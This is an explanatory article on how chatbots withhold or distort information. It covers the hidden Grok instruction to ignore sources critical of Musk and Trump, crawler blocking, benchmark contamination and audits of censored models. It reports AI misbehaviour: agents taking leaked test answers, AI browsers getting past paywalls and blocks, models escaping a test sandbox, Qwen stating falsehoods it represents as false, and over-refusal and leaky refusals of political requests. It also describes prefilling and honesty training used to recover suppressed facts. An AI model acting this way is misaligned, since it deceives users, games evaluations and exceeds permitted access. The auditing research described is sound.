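In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, the chatbot built into his social network X. Within days, users shared answers in which Grok named Musk the biggest source of misinformation on X. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that Grok also listed Musk and Donald Trump among the greatest threats to the United States.

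On 23 February, users found that xAI had tried to stop Grok from using some sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk “Spread Misinformation”* (Jackson, 2025) reports that a user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print the instructions it was following, which included "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." According to a post reproduced by MacRumors (2025), this instruction was in the prompt that Grok used for search results.

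A chatbot's description of itself is usually poor evidence, as ChatGPT's explanations of the "David Mayer" block showed. But the system prompt is part of a model's input, so the model can repeat it. Grok could still have invented a plausible rule, but Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, settled the question by confirming that the instruction was real.

Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. By his account, the employee saw negative posts about Grok's answers, thought the line would help and added it without asking anyone. The colleagues who reviewed the change missed it. He said that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk was never involved. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) put the question to Grok, which answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation". This fits with xAI having removed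 the line.

By 13 April, however, Grok had stopped naming either man. Its answer was now that the biggest spreader was hard to identify, and this stayed the same when The Decoder reworded the question. The Decoder took this consistency as a sign of a deliberate change, which is plausible. But xAI had not yet begun to publish its prompts, so outsiders could not tell whether a new instruction, further training or different search results had caused the change.

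### An instruction leaves the pages in place

Suppose an operator tells a chatbot to ignore all sources that say Venstrom took a bribe. The search tool still fetches the *Hask Courier*'s report, and the model has to read enough of it to know that the rule applies. If the model follows the rule imperfectly, its answer may still mention the bribe.

Removing the *Courier* from the search index is more dependable than instructing the model to ignore it, because the report then never reaches the model through search. Neither measure changes the weights, so a model trained on text about the bribe may still mention it. Refusal training could cover that case too, but a developer cannot undo it by deleting a line, which is how xAI withdrew its instruction.

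The Grok instruction also excluded sources based on their conclusions. It told Grok to discard only those critical of Musk and Trump, so the remaining evidence was bound to favour them. An answer based on that evidence could cite many real sources and give the reader no hint that any were missing. Blocking a newspaper, by contrast, removes all its articles, whether they criticise Musk or defend him.

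People who test AI models have reason to distrust such instructions. Many test questions and their answers are online, so a model with a search tool can look them up. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) proposes a form on which testers record how they prevented this. It does not accept a system prompt that tells the model not to look for the answers, because the test would then depend on the model obeying it. The paper's main remedy is to cut off the model's access to the network, but even that can fail. In July 2026, models in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems.

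### What outsiders can check in xAI's published prompts

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after a second incident. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt, and Grok began talking about "white genocide" in South Africa. The company called the change unauthorised, as it had in February. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made it had got around xAI's review process. xAI promised stricter checks, a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, and publication of its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. xAI describes the collection there as covering the Grok chat assistant and the Grok account that replies to posts on X.

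Anyone can now read the published text and compare versions, so an instruction like the one in February would be easy to spot if xAI published it. In July 2025, Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported another instruction about sources, an update that told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased." This instruction names nobody and leaves Grok to decide which viewpoints are subjective, so its effect on any particular answer is harder to predict than the February instruction's.

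The prompt xAI publishes may not be the one Grok is using. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks that July, xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that this line did not appear in the published history. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, so an instruction could go live and be withdrawn without ever becoming public. Willison recommended that xAI automate the process.

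The prompts also don't show how xAI trained the model, how its search tool ranks pages, or whether a filter checks the answers. If Grok's answers about Musk changed while the published prompt stayed the same, outsiders could conclude only that something else had changed or that the published prompt was out of date.

### How many websites block AI crawlers

Website owners most often use robots.txt to keep AI companies out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected these files from the million most visited websites in September 2025. They counted the sites that closed themselves completely to each crawler:

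| Crawler | Main purpose | Sites blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training | 10.6% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | Public archive, widely used for training | 9.5% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training | 9.1% |
| Google-Extended | Training | 8.9% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Fetching pages for a user's question | 6.5% |
| Claude-Web (Anthropic) | Fetching pages for a user's question | 6.1% |
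| PerplexityBot | AI search | 6.0% |
| Googlebot | Ordinary Google search | 4.0% |

Popular sites block more often, and 25.2 per cent of the top thousand excluded GPTBot. So did 34.2 per cent of 3,668 news outlets. The website Media Bias/Fact Check rates outlets for factual reporting, and 55.4 per cent of those with a high rating blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7 per cent of those with a low rating. If OpenAI obeys every block, it can collect unreliable news more easily than reliable news. The imbalance should be smaller in search, because news outlets of all kinds were less likely to block ChatGPT-User.

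FineWeb, a public training set drawn from Common Crawl, shows signs of such a shift. Text from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46 per cent of the 2020 release to 0.26 per cent of the 2025 release. Blocking may have contributed, but OpenAI only announced in August 2023 that website owners could block GPTBot, so other changes could also explain part of the fall.

Some publishers, including the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, allowed OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but blocked others. Two chatbots may answer the same question from different newspapers because of contracts their users don't know about.

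These blocks depend on AI companies' good faith, because robots.txt is only a request. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta complied. But they also note that if a site blocks GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User, its text can still appear in users' chats, and a company that trains on those chats may also train on that text.

### Twenty websites with invented facts

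Blocking a crawler stops new visits, but the company may already have a copy of the page. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, tested what happens to such copies:

1. They put up 20 websites about fictional people and companies. Each had ten blanks for details such as a home town.
2. A program filled the blanks differently for each visitor. Google's crawler might read that Alice came from New York, while the crawler for Brave, a smaller search engine, read that she came from Los Angeles. A chatbot that answered "Los Angeles" must have got the page by way of Brave.
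3. After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites. Eighteen returned planted details.
4. They then took ten of the sites offline and added a robots.txt file to the other ten that told all crawlers to stay away. They repeated their questions one and two weeks later.

Twelve of the 18 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, kept returning the planted details in both cases. The more detailed results suggest a thirteenth, Solar, from the Korean company Upstage. Because the details were invented, no other website had them, so chatbots that repeated them while the site was offline must have used stored copies.

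Some of those copies belonged to the chatbot's own company. ChatGPT, for example, returned the version served to OpenAI's search crawler. Others came from a search engine's index: Claude and Mistral's Vibe returned the version for Brave, while Grok, Qwen and Perplexity returned the one for Google. An owner who blocks ClaudeBot by name may therefore still find the site quoted by Claude. To prevent that, the owner would also have to leave Brave's index. Keeping the site out of the chatbots that use Google's index would mean removing it from Google. Few owners can accept that, judging by the 4 per cent figure for Googlebot.

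In other cases, websites had no crawler name to block. Kimi, Solar and several others returned versions of pages that the sites had served to visitors identifying themselves as ordinary browsers.

IBM's Granite, Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova stopped returning the details when the sites went offline, but kept returning them when robots.txt blocked crawlers. The systems may have ignored the file, or they may have checked that a page still existed before using a stored copy. Seiden and colleagues say their results cannot prove that a crawler broke the rules.

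Only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai clearly stopped in both cases, and it returned the details again once the sites were back. Duck.ai and Microsoft's Copilot both use an OpenAI model, but Copilot did not stop, so the difference probably comes from how the two services retrieve pages. Duck.ai's behavior also shows that a chatbot company can choose to respect a late block.

Every block in the test came after the crawlers had already visited, so the results do not show how well robots.txt works on a new site that uses it from the first day. The test also lasted only two weeks, and the stored copies might have expired later. OpenAI says its search takes about 24 hours to adjust to a changed robots.txt file, yet ChatGPT was still using its copy after two weeks, possibly because the 24 hours apply to new visits and not to pages already stored.

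### How AI browsers got around blocked articles

Unlike these invented facts, real news gets repeated by other people. In October 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center tried two browsers with built-in AI agents, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. They described the results in Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025).

Atlas seemed to avoid opening articles from publishers that were suing OpenAI, including Ziff Davis, which owns the technology magazine PCMag. When the researchers asked for a summary of a PCMag article, Atlas assembled one from tweets about it, syndicated versions, citations in other outlets and related coverage. Tweets and citations contain only the parts of an article that someone chose to repeat, but a syndicated version can contain the whole text at another address, where a block on PCMag's own website doesn't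 apply.

When asked to summarise an article from the New York Times, which was also suing OpenAI, Atlas instead summarised reports on the same subject from the Guardian, the Washington Post, Reuters and the Associated Press. Three of the four had licensing agreements with OpenAI. This protects the Times's article better but may serve readers worse, because the summary would omit anything that only the Times had discovered. Readers who wanted a quick summary might not notice that it was based on other articles.

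Both browsers also produced the full text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article in MIT Technology Review. The ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity replied that they could not, because the magazine blocked their crawlers. But to a website, Atlas looks like a person using Chrome. The magazine also sends the whole article to every visitor and then covers it with a request to subscribe, so software can still read the text. The Wall Street Journal avoids this by sending the text only after a subscriber logs in.

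These were a few trials of new products, and the results may not be repeatable. MediaPost's *Pushing Past The Paywall* relays a report that the technology site Gadgets 360 later tried to get the same MIT article and was refused. OpenAI and Perplexity may have changed their browsers by then, or the agents may behave differently from one attempt to the next.

### Blocking one site in a controlled test

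The best measurements of what blocking a domain achieves come from research on leaked test answers. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), three search agents from Perplexity answered questions from standard tests for AI models. One test was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Its creators restrict access to the official copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies that included the answers. The agents found these copies for about 3.4 per cent of the questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then saw a different one in the dataset and used that instead.

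The agents were more accurate on questions they had found copies of, but those questions might also have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15 per cent, apparently meaning percentage points. One agent had found copies of 84 questions, so the block would have lowered its score on all 2,500 questions by about 13 correct answers, or half a percentage point.

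When the researchers turned off search entirely, scores on Humanity's Last Exam dropped much further than when they blocked only Hugging Face, and the strongest agent lost about two thirds of its score. Much of the useful material was therefore on other sites. Some of it was legitimate background, but some may have been test questions quoted in research papers or on blogs.

To separate the two, Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each test was published, which should exclude every copy of it. Scores were lower than with unrestricted search but well above those with no search, so later pages accounted for part of the gain from search. This is only a rough guide, because the date limit also removes legitimate new information and may let some recent pages through. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) consider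 search engines' date filters too unreliable for such tests and recommend a frozen copy of the web.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later located many of the other copies. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, they tested agents on medical exam questions, which circulate on revision websites, in question banks and on forums. Alibaba's Tongyi agent found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one Indian exam set. Its current answer was right 19 per cent of the time before it found a leaked answer and 79 per cent of the time one step later. The 19 per cent figure is somewhat too low, because the researchers counted steps with no answer yet as wrong.

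Wang and colleagues also found that web addresses are a poor guide to leaks. On two of the six tests, the agent did worse on questions for which its search had returned suspicious addresses. Like a list of names, a domain list blocks both too little and too much. One that covers only Hugging Face misses the revision websites, while blocking a suspicious-looking site also removes many pages that contain no answer.

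Finding an answer does not always raise the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 exam questions, but it got 99 per cent right with search and 97 per cent without. Wang and colleagues put the largest inflation in their tests at 4 per cent, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They seem to have compared the agent's overall score of 24.8 per cent with its 20.8 per cent on questions where the search returned no suspicious addresses. But their detector found leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the difference may be because one group of questions was easier.

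Restricting search to approved sources works better than blocking bad ones, as long as the approved sources don't contain the forbidden material. An agent from the company Valyu, which seems to use curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, opened no leaked answers to the same 100 questions. But its leakage rate was 78 per cent on another test, whose questions came from PubMed articles.

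Anthropic came across the same problem when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require difficult web research. It identified 11 answers that Claude had reached in an unintended way, added the leaks to its blocklist and ran those questions again. Claude still answered eight correctly. The score alone doesn't show whether Claude did the research properly the second time or found the answers on another page.

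### Why the fact survives the block

A domain block removes an address from the search, and the fact remains available wherever someone else has repeated it. Suppose each website that mentions Venstrom's bribe has a 40 per cent chance of appearing in the chatbot's search results, independently of the others. With *n* such websites, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.6^*n*. Blocking one of them reduces *n* by one:

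| Websites that report the bribe | Chance of finding it before the block | Chance after blocking one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 64% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 87% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 99.0% |

Real websites are not independent, and a search engine may rank the original report far above the sites that repeat it. Blocking the most prominent source could then matter much more than the table suggests. The first few sites to repeat a fact would still make it much harder to block, and after that, blocking any one site would make little difference.

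The instruction to Grok identified sources by an accusation they made instead of by their web address. Unlike a blocklist, it therefore applied to every website that repeated the accusation, including ones that nobody at xAI had heard of. But xAI had to rely on Grok to recognise the accusation however a source worded it, and to obey the instruction.

The exception is a fact with only one source. If the *Courier* alone reported the bribe and nobody quoted it, blocking the newspaper removes the story from the search results, as in the first row of the table. Local reporting, original documents and exclusive stories are most at risk. Even then, the story may remain for a while in stored copies, as Seiden's invented facts did, or permanently in the weights of a model trained on the *Courier*.

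## Audits of what chatbots and open models withhold

The largest audits of what chatbots withhold consist of asking questions and reading the answers, which is the only method available to most people. These audits work well for comparing models, languages and subjects, but often can't be used to distinguish a trained refusal from a filter. With an open-weight model, auditors can do more, such as recover facts that the model's usual answers contradict.

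### One question about 2,371 political figures

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models the same request, in up to six languages, to tell them about a named person. They used the names of 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats, soldiers and political scientists and collected 156,486 answers. Another model compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia page and classed 3.3 per cent as refusals and 8.8 per cent as descriptions of someone else.

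DeepSeek and Qwen refused requests about Chinese figures more often than requests about others. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, most often refused requests about people born in Russia, and they refused very often in Russian. Other models did not follow this pattern. Mistral, a French model, refused most in Arabic, while Claude and GPT-4o refused more in Chinese.

Noels and colleagues then used the form of each refusal to guess where it came from:

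- **An error message** suggests a filter outside the model. Only DeepSeek and Gemini produced these.
- **The same sentence in reply to many different questions** suggests a prewritten message that a filter puts in place of the answer. GigaChat and YandexGPT did this, and occasionally Baidu's Wenxiaoyan.
- **Any other refusal** suggests training, because the model seems to have worded it afresh. All the models produced some.

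The inference from error messages is sound. Repeated sentences are weaker evidence, because a model can learn a stock reply in training, as R1 did with its statements about Taiwan. The other answers counted as refusals include some in which a model said it did not know the person, and at least one that looks harmless. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini pointed out that the name could mean an Irish revolutionary or an American astronaut.

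The comparison of filter settings is hard to interpret because the two runs used different versions of Gemini. The researchers ran one with its adjustable safety filters off and the other with the default settings, which they took to represent the app. The second run produced many more refusals, especially about people from the United States and other developed countries. The error messages show that filters blocked some answers, but nobody can tell how much of the overall difference came from the filters rather than the change of model.

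Noels and colleagues also counted an omission whenever a model left out something that at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned, such as a crime that a person was accused of. Wenxiaoyan refused few questions about Chinese figures but left out a lot, which resembles the move from refusals to approved answers in newer Qwen models. However, the three models with the most omissions (Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude) also wrote the shortest answers. The models agreed on an accusation or a good deed in this category for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so there is little evidence about them.

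### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that ten models refused 34 per cent of requests to criticise governments with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of requests to criticise freer ones. In March 2026, the Board tested requests about five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely use them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

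In each place, the Board picked four targets: a named leader, the leader's office, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. It made seven requests about each target. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support the government. The last two asked for a justification of violence and a violent satire. With five repeats, this came to 14,000 attempts, of which 13,524 produced a response.

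The Board made all its requests in English through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, with their optional filters turned off. It counted a flyer or limerick as refused if the model declined or wrote something neutral or flattering. A classifier sorted the responses and agreed with human reviewers 97 per cent of the time on a separate sample.

The two averages hide large differences between models. For eight of the ten, the Board gives these refusal rates for flyers and limericks:

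| Model | Freer places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the Board's "Claude Sonnet 4") | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Speech laws made no significant difference to how often the models refused to give an opinion (41 per cent for both groups) or to write about violence (94 and 92 per cent).

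Some refusals mentioned local laws, including several by Gemini 3 Pro about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. But caution about the law cannot fully explain the pattern of refusals. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five flyers criticising President Erdoğan by name, although Turkey is in the restrictive group. Claude Sonnet refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four places in the freer group. It may have learned to refuse more often when a request touches on China's disputes.

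The Board's table of refusals about Taiwan contradicts its text for some other models. For example, the table lists a refusal rate of 25 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, but according to the text, this model never refused a request for a flyer or limerick. All the figures would agree if the table's Gemini rows were swapped with its DeepSeek rows, and its two GPT rows with each other. The 25 per cent would then belong to DeepSeek-V3.2.

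The models' explanations did not help account for their refusals. Claude Sonnet refused to write a flyer about Erdoğan on the grounds that it made no such material about any political figure, "regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers about King Charles.

When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to say there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government than against a freer one. This need not mean they approved of restrictive governments, since 57 per cent of the 232 answers advising against protest in restrictive places mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent of the 145 such answers about freer places. DeepSeek-V3.2's answers about China look more like approval, since all 60 of its opinions favoured the authorities.

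The Board's report contains no replies from the companies. The Associated Press said on the day of publication that it had emailed several of them for a response (*AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech*, ABC News, 2026).

### Why neither audit can find the cause

The Board had switched off the cloud filters and received no error codes for blocked content, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. It could not determine why the models refused, because several causes could produce the same refusal. A model's training data may have included many news stories about people going to prison for mocking the Thai king. Its developer may have rewarded caution about politics in general, or trained it to respect local laws.

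The Board suspects that weak, irregular patterns come from the training data and consistent ones from later training, but it did not test this. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 per cent of requests about restrictive places, while its Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Only Google knows whether it trained both models on similar text, but if it did, later training is the more likely cause of the difference.

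Noels and colleagues also say that it is often impossible to judge whether a company intended a refusal. Both audits accessed most or all of their models through developer interfaces, so their results may not apply to people who use the apps.

### Election answers and the choice of interface

The access route was publicly disputed shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the test had covered 151,872 answers by late October, and that accuracy differed between questions in English and in Spanish.

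McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the figures. In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent had errors that could mislead a voter. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

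Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of their work through the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers said they had compared Claude's answers there with those on the web and found them similar. If so, any missing safeguards do not explain the error rate. But outsiders can't check this internal comparison, and similar overall rates could hide differences on particular questions.

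Anthropic also said it had recently changed the default instructions on its website to improve Claude's replies to people who want voting advice. A program that uses the developer interface supplies its own instructions, so a test through that interface would not detect the change.

In its own test, NPR posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter and asked five chatbots which candidates to choose in New York, advice that chatbots are supposed to withhold. All five declined at first. After two or three messages, all except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. The testers call these "leaky refusals". An audit of first replies alone would have shown all five chatbots withholding recommendations.

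OpenAI objected that the test was designed to get a particular answer and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 per cent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September. Both are reasonable points about how often voters get such lists, but they do not address the complaint from Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, who told NPR that if there is a rule against recommending candidates, "it has to work every time."

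### Using refused topics to find more

All these audits began with a list of subjects that the auditors had chosen. As with the fixed question banks in China's standard, a model can suppress something that nobody thought to put on the list. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program that finds the subjects itself, much as a web crawler follows links from page to page:

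1. The program gives the model a sensitive subject and writes the first words of its answer, so that it continues with a list of related subjects. Auditors call this *prefilling*.
2. It removes subjects that are nearly the same as ones already found.
3. For each new subject, the model writes six requests that a user might make. The program submits them in the ordinary way, without writing any of the answer. If the model refuses at least half, the subject counts as refused.
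4. The program picks one of the refused subjects at random and starts again.

The separate check in step 3 is important because prefilling can put the auditor's own ideas into the answer. A subject that the model lists but discusses freely does not count as withheld. The check can miss subjects that a model refuses only some of the time. If a model refused three in ten requests about a subject, the check would miss that subject about three times in four.

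To find out how much the crawler misses, Rager and colleagues tested it on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose safety training data is public and covers 36 topics. According to the paper's abstract, the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the results section gives a proportion of 0.83, which is 30 out of 36, and its breakdown by category also adds up to 30. Most of the topics it missed concerned the kind of request, such as a user sharing a dream, rather than danger or politics.

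Asking Tulu directly which topics it would refuse found 28 of the 36 and took fewer prompts than the crawler. On DeepSeek-R1-70B, one of the distilled models, however, the crawler found topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that direct questioning did not. Naseh and colleagues had found almost no suppression in the distilled models with their fixed set of English questions, so an auditor who relied on that set alone would have missed these refusals.

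The crawl also provided more evidence that R1 sometimes skips its reasoning. In a set of 150 refusals and 150 other answers, the distilled model skipped its reasoning in 96 per cent of the refusals. It also did so before some short, harmless answers and some long, official-sounding ones. Skipping the reasoning did not cause many refusals by itself. When the researchers forced the model to skip it on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

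The crawler also misses some suppression because it looks for refusals. It could flag almost nothing in a model that answers every political question with the official account, as small Qwen3.5 models did in the test described earlier.

### Perplexity's "decensored" R1

In 2025, the AI search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship. Perplexity tested the model on a fixed set of questions and found no remaining political censorship. Rager and colleagues ran their crawler on the version with 70 billion parameters. The model resisted censorship at full precision, but after the researchers compressed it by rounding its weights to 8 bits, it again refused in line with the Communist Party's position.

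The cause may be the same as when compression brings back unlearned knowledge. Rager and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of compression, so it is unclear how common the effect is.

It could affect many users, though. The weights of a model this size take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and 70 gigabytes at one byte, so anyone with limited hardware is likely to choose the compressed version. A developer who wants to show that a model is free of censorship would need to test its compressed versions too.

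### Recovering facts that Qwen3 denies

A list of refused topics does not show whether the model knows anything about them. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, using two open-weight Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Both often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, the banned religious movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs.

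The first sign that the models knew better was that they sometimes answered correctly. Asked repeatedly about the Uyghurs, Qwen3 usually denied any mistreatment but occasionally described it accurately. To measure how much more it knew, the researchers needed questions with known answers:

1. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, and Qwen3-32B answered each one five times.
2. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They used ten to adjust their methods and 90 for the final test.
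3. GPT-4.1-mini, which is about as capable as the Qwen models but does not censor these subjects, answered each question 20 times. The researchers extracted the separate facts and kept those that appeared in at least three answers.
4. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked the facts. More than 1,500 remained.

For a question about how people in China commemorate Tiananmen, for example, the facts included candles and the image of the man who stood in front of the tanks. The researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B answered badly, so the scores do not show how often it misleads people in everyday use.

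They then tried several classes of method for getting more truthful answers:

| Class of method | How well it worked |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to be honest | Depended heavily on the model |
| Letting the model continue a text outside the usual chat format | Among the best |
| Putting unrelated questions and correct answers before the real question | Among the best |
| Training the model further to be honest about unrelated subjects | Among the best, especially for the smaller model |
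| Removing the internal signal for refusal, or adding one for truthfulness | Not among the best |
| Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own | Worse than simply asking |

Honesty training on the smaller model produced the clearest gain, raising the share of facts recovered from 26 to 73 per cent. The researchers pooled ten answers to each question and counted a fact as recovered if more answers stated it than contradicted it.

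None of the training examples concerned the sensitive subjects, so the model could not have learned the facts from them. A model might guess a few, since candles are common at memorials everywhere, but guessing could hardly account for a rise from 26 to 73 per cent. Most of these facts must therefore already have been in the weights.

The more truthful answers may have had less to do with honesty than the method's name suggests. Training on ordinary chat examples also made the answers more truthful, as did putting random conversations before the question. The censorship may be fairly fragile and disappear when the situation no longer resembles the model's training. This would also fit the relative ease with which Perplexity seems to have removed it from R1.

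The two methods that need no access to the weights also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. No method eliminated all false answers. When every method fails to recover a fact, it is unclear whether the model never learned it or a better method could recover it.

### Having a model check its own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could detect Qwen3's false answers without already knowing the facts. The simplest method, which worked best overall, was to show Qwen3 one of its own answers as if another model had written it and ask whether it was accurate. Qwen3 did nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini, which has no such censorship. So the censorship affects what Qwen3 writes about these subjects much more than how it judges answers attributed to another model.

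Asking the model directly whether its last answer contained anything inaccurate was less reliable. The larger model flagged many of its false answers this way but also raised more false alarms. The smaller model flagged truthful answers more often than false ones.

The researchers also trained linear probes, the kind of detector that Anthropic uses to read Claude's activations. They used pairs of identical statements, one written under an instruction to be accurate and the other under an instruction to be inaccurate. The probes did worse than self-checking for the larger model and about as well for the smaller one, and they needed far less computation. The training data did not include the political subjects, so the probes' success is further evidence that Qwen3 represents these statements as false while making them.

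These results probably overstate the detectors' performance somewhat, because the researchers left out answers on which their measures of truthfulness disagreed, and real answers often mix true and false statements. Self-checking also cannot reveal a falsehood that the model learned as fact. If every document in its training data gave family reasons for Venstrom's resignation, the model would rate that answer as accurate.

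### Changing one thing at a time

Auditors can combine these ideas to find where a system blocks an answer, as long as they change only one thing in each test. The Board did this by changing only the government in its request. Noels and colleagues did not follow this rule in their two Gemini runs, since they changed both the filters and the model.

| What the auditor changes | Result | Likely cause | Other possible explanation |
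|---|---|---|---|
| From the app to the developer interface | The answer appears | A filter or instruction in the app | The two may use different model versions |
| From the company's servers to a private copy of the weights | The answer appears | A filter or instruction on the servers | The private copy may be compressed or older |
| Search on instead of off | The answer appears | The fact is missing from the weights, or the model won't state it unaided | The search may have led the service to use a different model |
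| Search off instead of on | The answer appears | The search returns one-sided pages, or a filter reacts to them | The pages may be irrelevant and distract the model |
| A description instead of a name | The answer appears | A keyword filter | The description may give away part of the answer |
| Another language | The answer appears | Separate keyword lists, or training that differs by language | The model may have read more about the subject in that language |
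| An older model version | The answer appears | Training of the newer version | The company may have changed a filter at the same time |

Each test also needs a control question, such as why the mayor of a neighbouring town resigned. If the service fails to answer that too, it may be overloaded or bad at local history. Auditors should repeat every test often enough to catch irregular blocks, and alternate between the tests so that an update does not affect only one of them. They should also record which version of the model answered, if the service reveals it.

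Suppose an auditor wants to know why a chatbot never mentions the bribe when people ask about Venstrom's resignation. The auditor runs each of these invented tests 20 times:

| Test | Names the bribe | Gives family reasons | Doesn't know | Cut off mid-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App, search on | 0 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| App, search off | 0 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| App, search off, question without her name | 9 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
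| Developer interface, search off | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Developer interface, search on | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

With search off, the model names the bribe 15 times through the developer interface, while the app cuts off 14 of its answers. The model can therefore produce the story, and a filter in the app removes it. A hidden instruction would have changed what the model wrote instead of cutting the answer off partway.

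The filter seems to block answers that contain both the surname and the bribe. The app let through the 18 answers that named Venstrom but gave family reasons. When the question left out her name, nine answers mentioned the bribe but called her only "the mayor", and the app let those through too.

The main reason users never hear about the bribe is search, not the filter. In the developer interface, where there is no sign of the filter, turning search on reduces the number of correct answers from 15 to 3. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The model apparently gives more weight to the town hall's website than to what it learned in training. If the company removed only the filter, most users would still read that Venstrom left for family reasons.

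The auditor can also check the links the search returns. If the *Hask Courier* is missing, its robots.txt file will show whether the newspaper asks crawlers to stay away. If the file allows crawlers, the operator may have excluded the newspaper, or the search engine may have ranked it too low. An auditor who can connect the model to a different search engine could test the second possibility.

### What a closed system still hides

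The example works because one access route gives the answer. If every test had ended in "I don't know", the auditor of a closed system could not tell ignorance from a trained reply or a hidden instruction that applies to every access route. Putting the *Courier*'s article in the prompt would help a little, because if the model still refused to discuss the bribe, ignorance could not be the reason. But if it summarised the article correctly, it might only be repeating what it had just read.

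An auditor could try the methods that worked on Qwen3 on any open-weight model. With a closed model, the auditor can still put unrelated examples before the question, but usually cannot examine the model's activations. The auditor can train a closed model further only if the company offers this, and on the company's terms.

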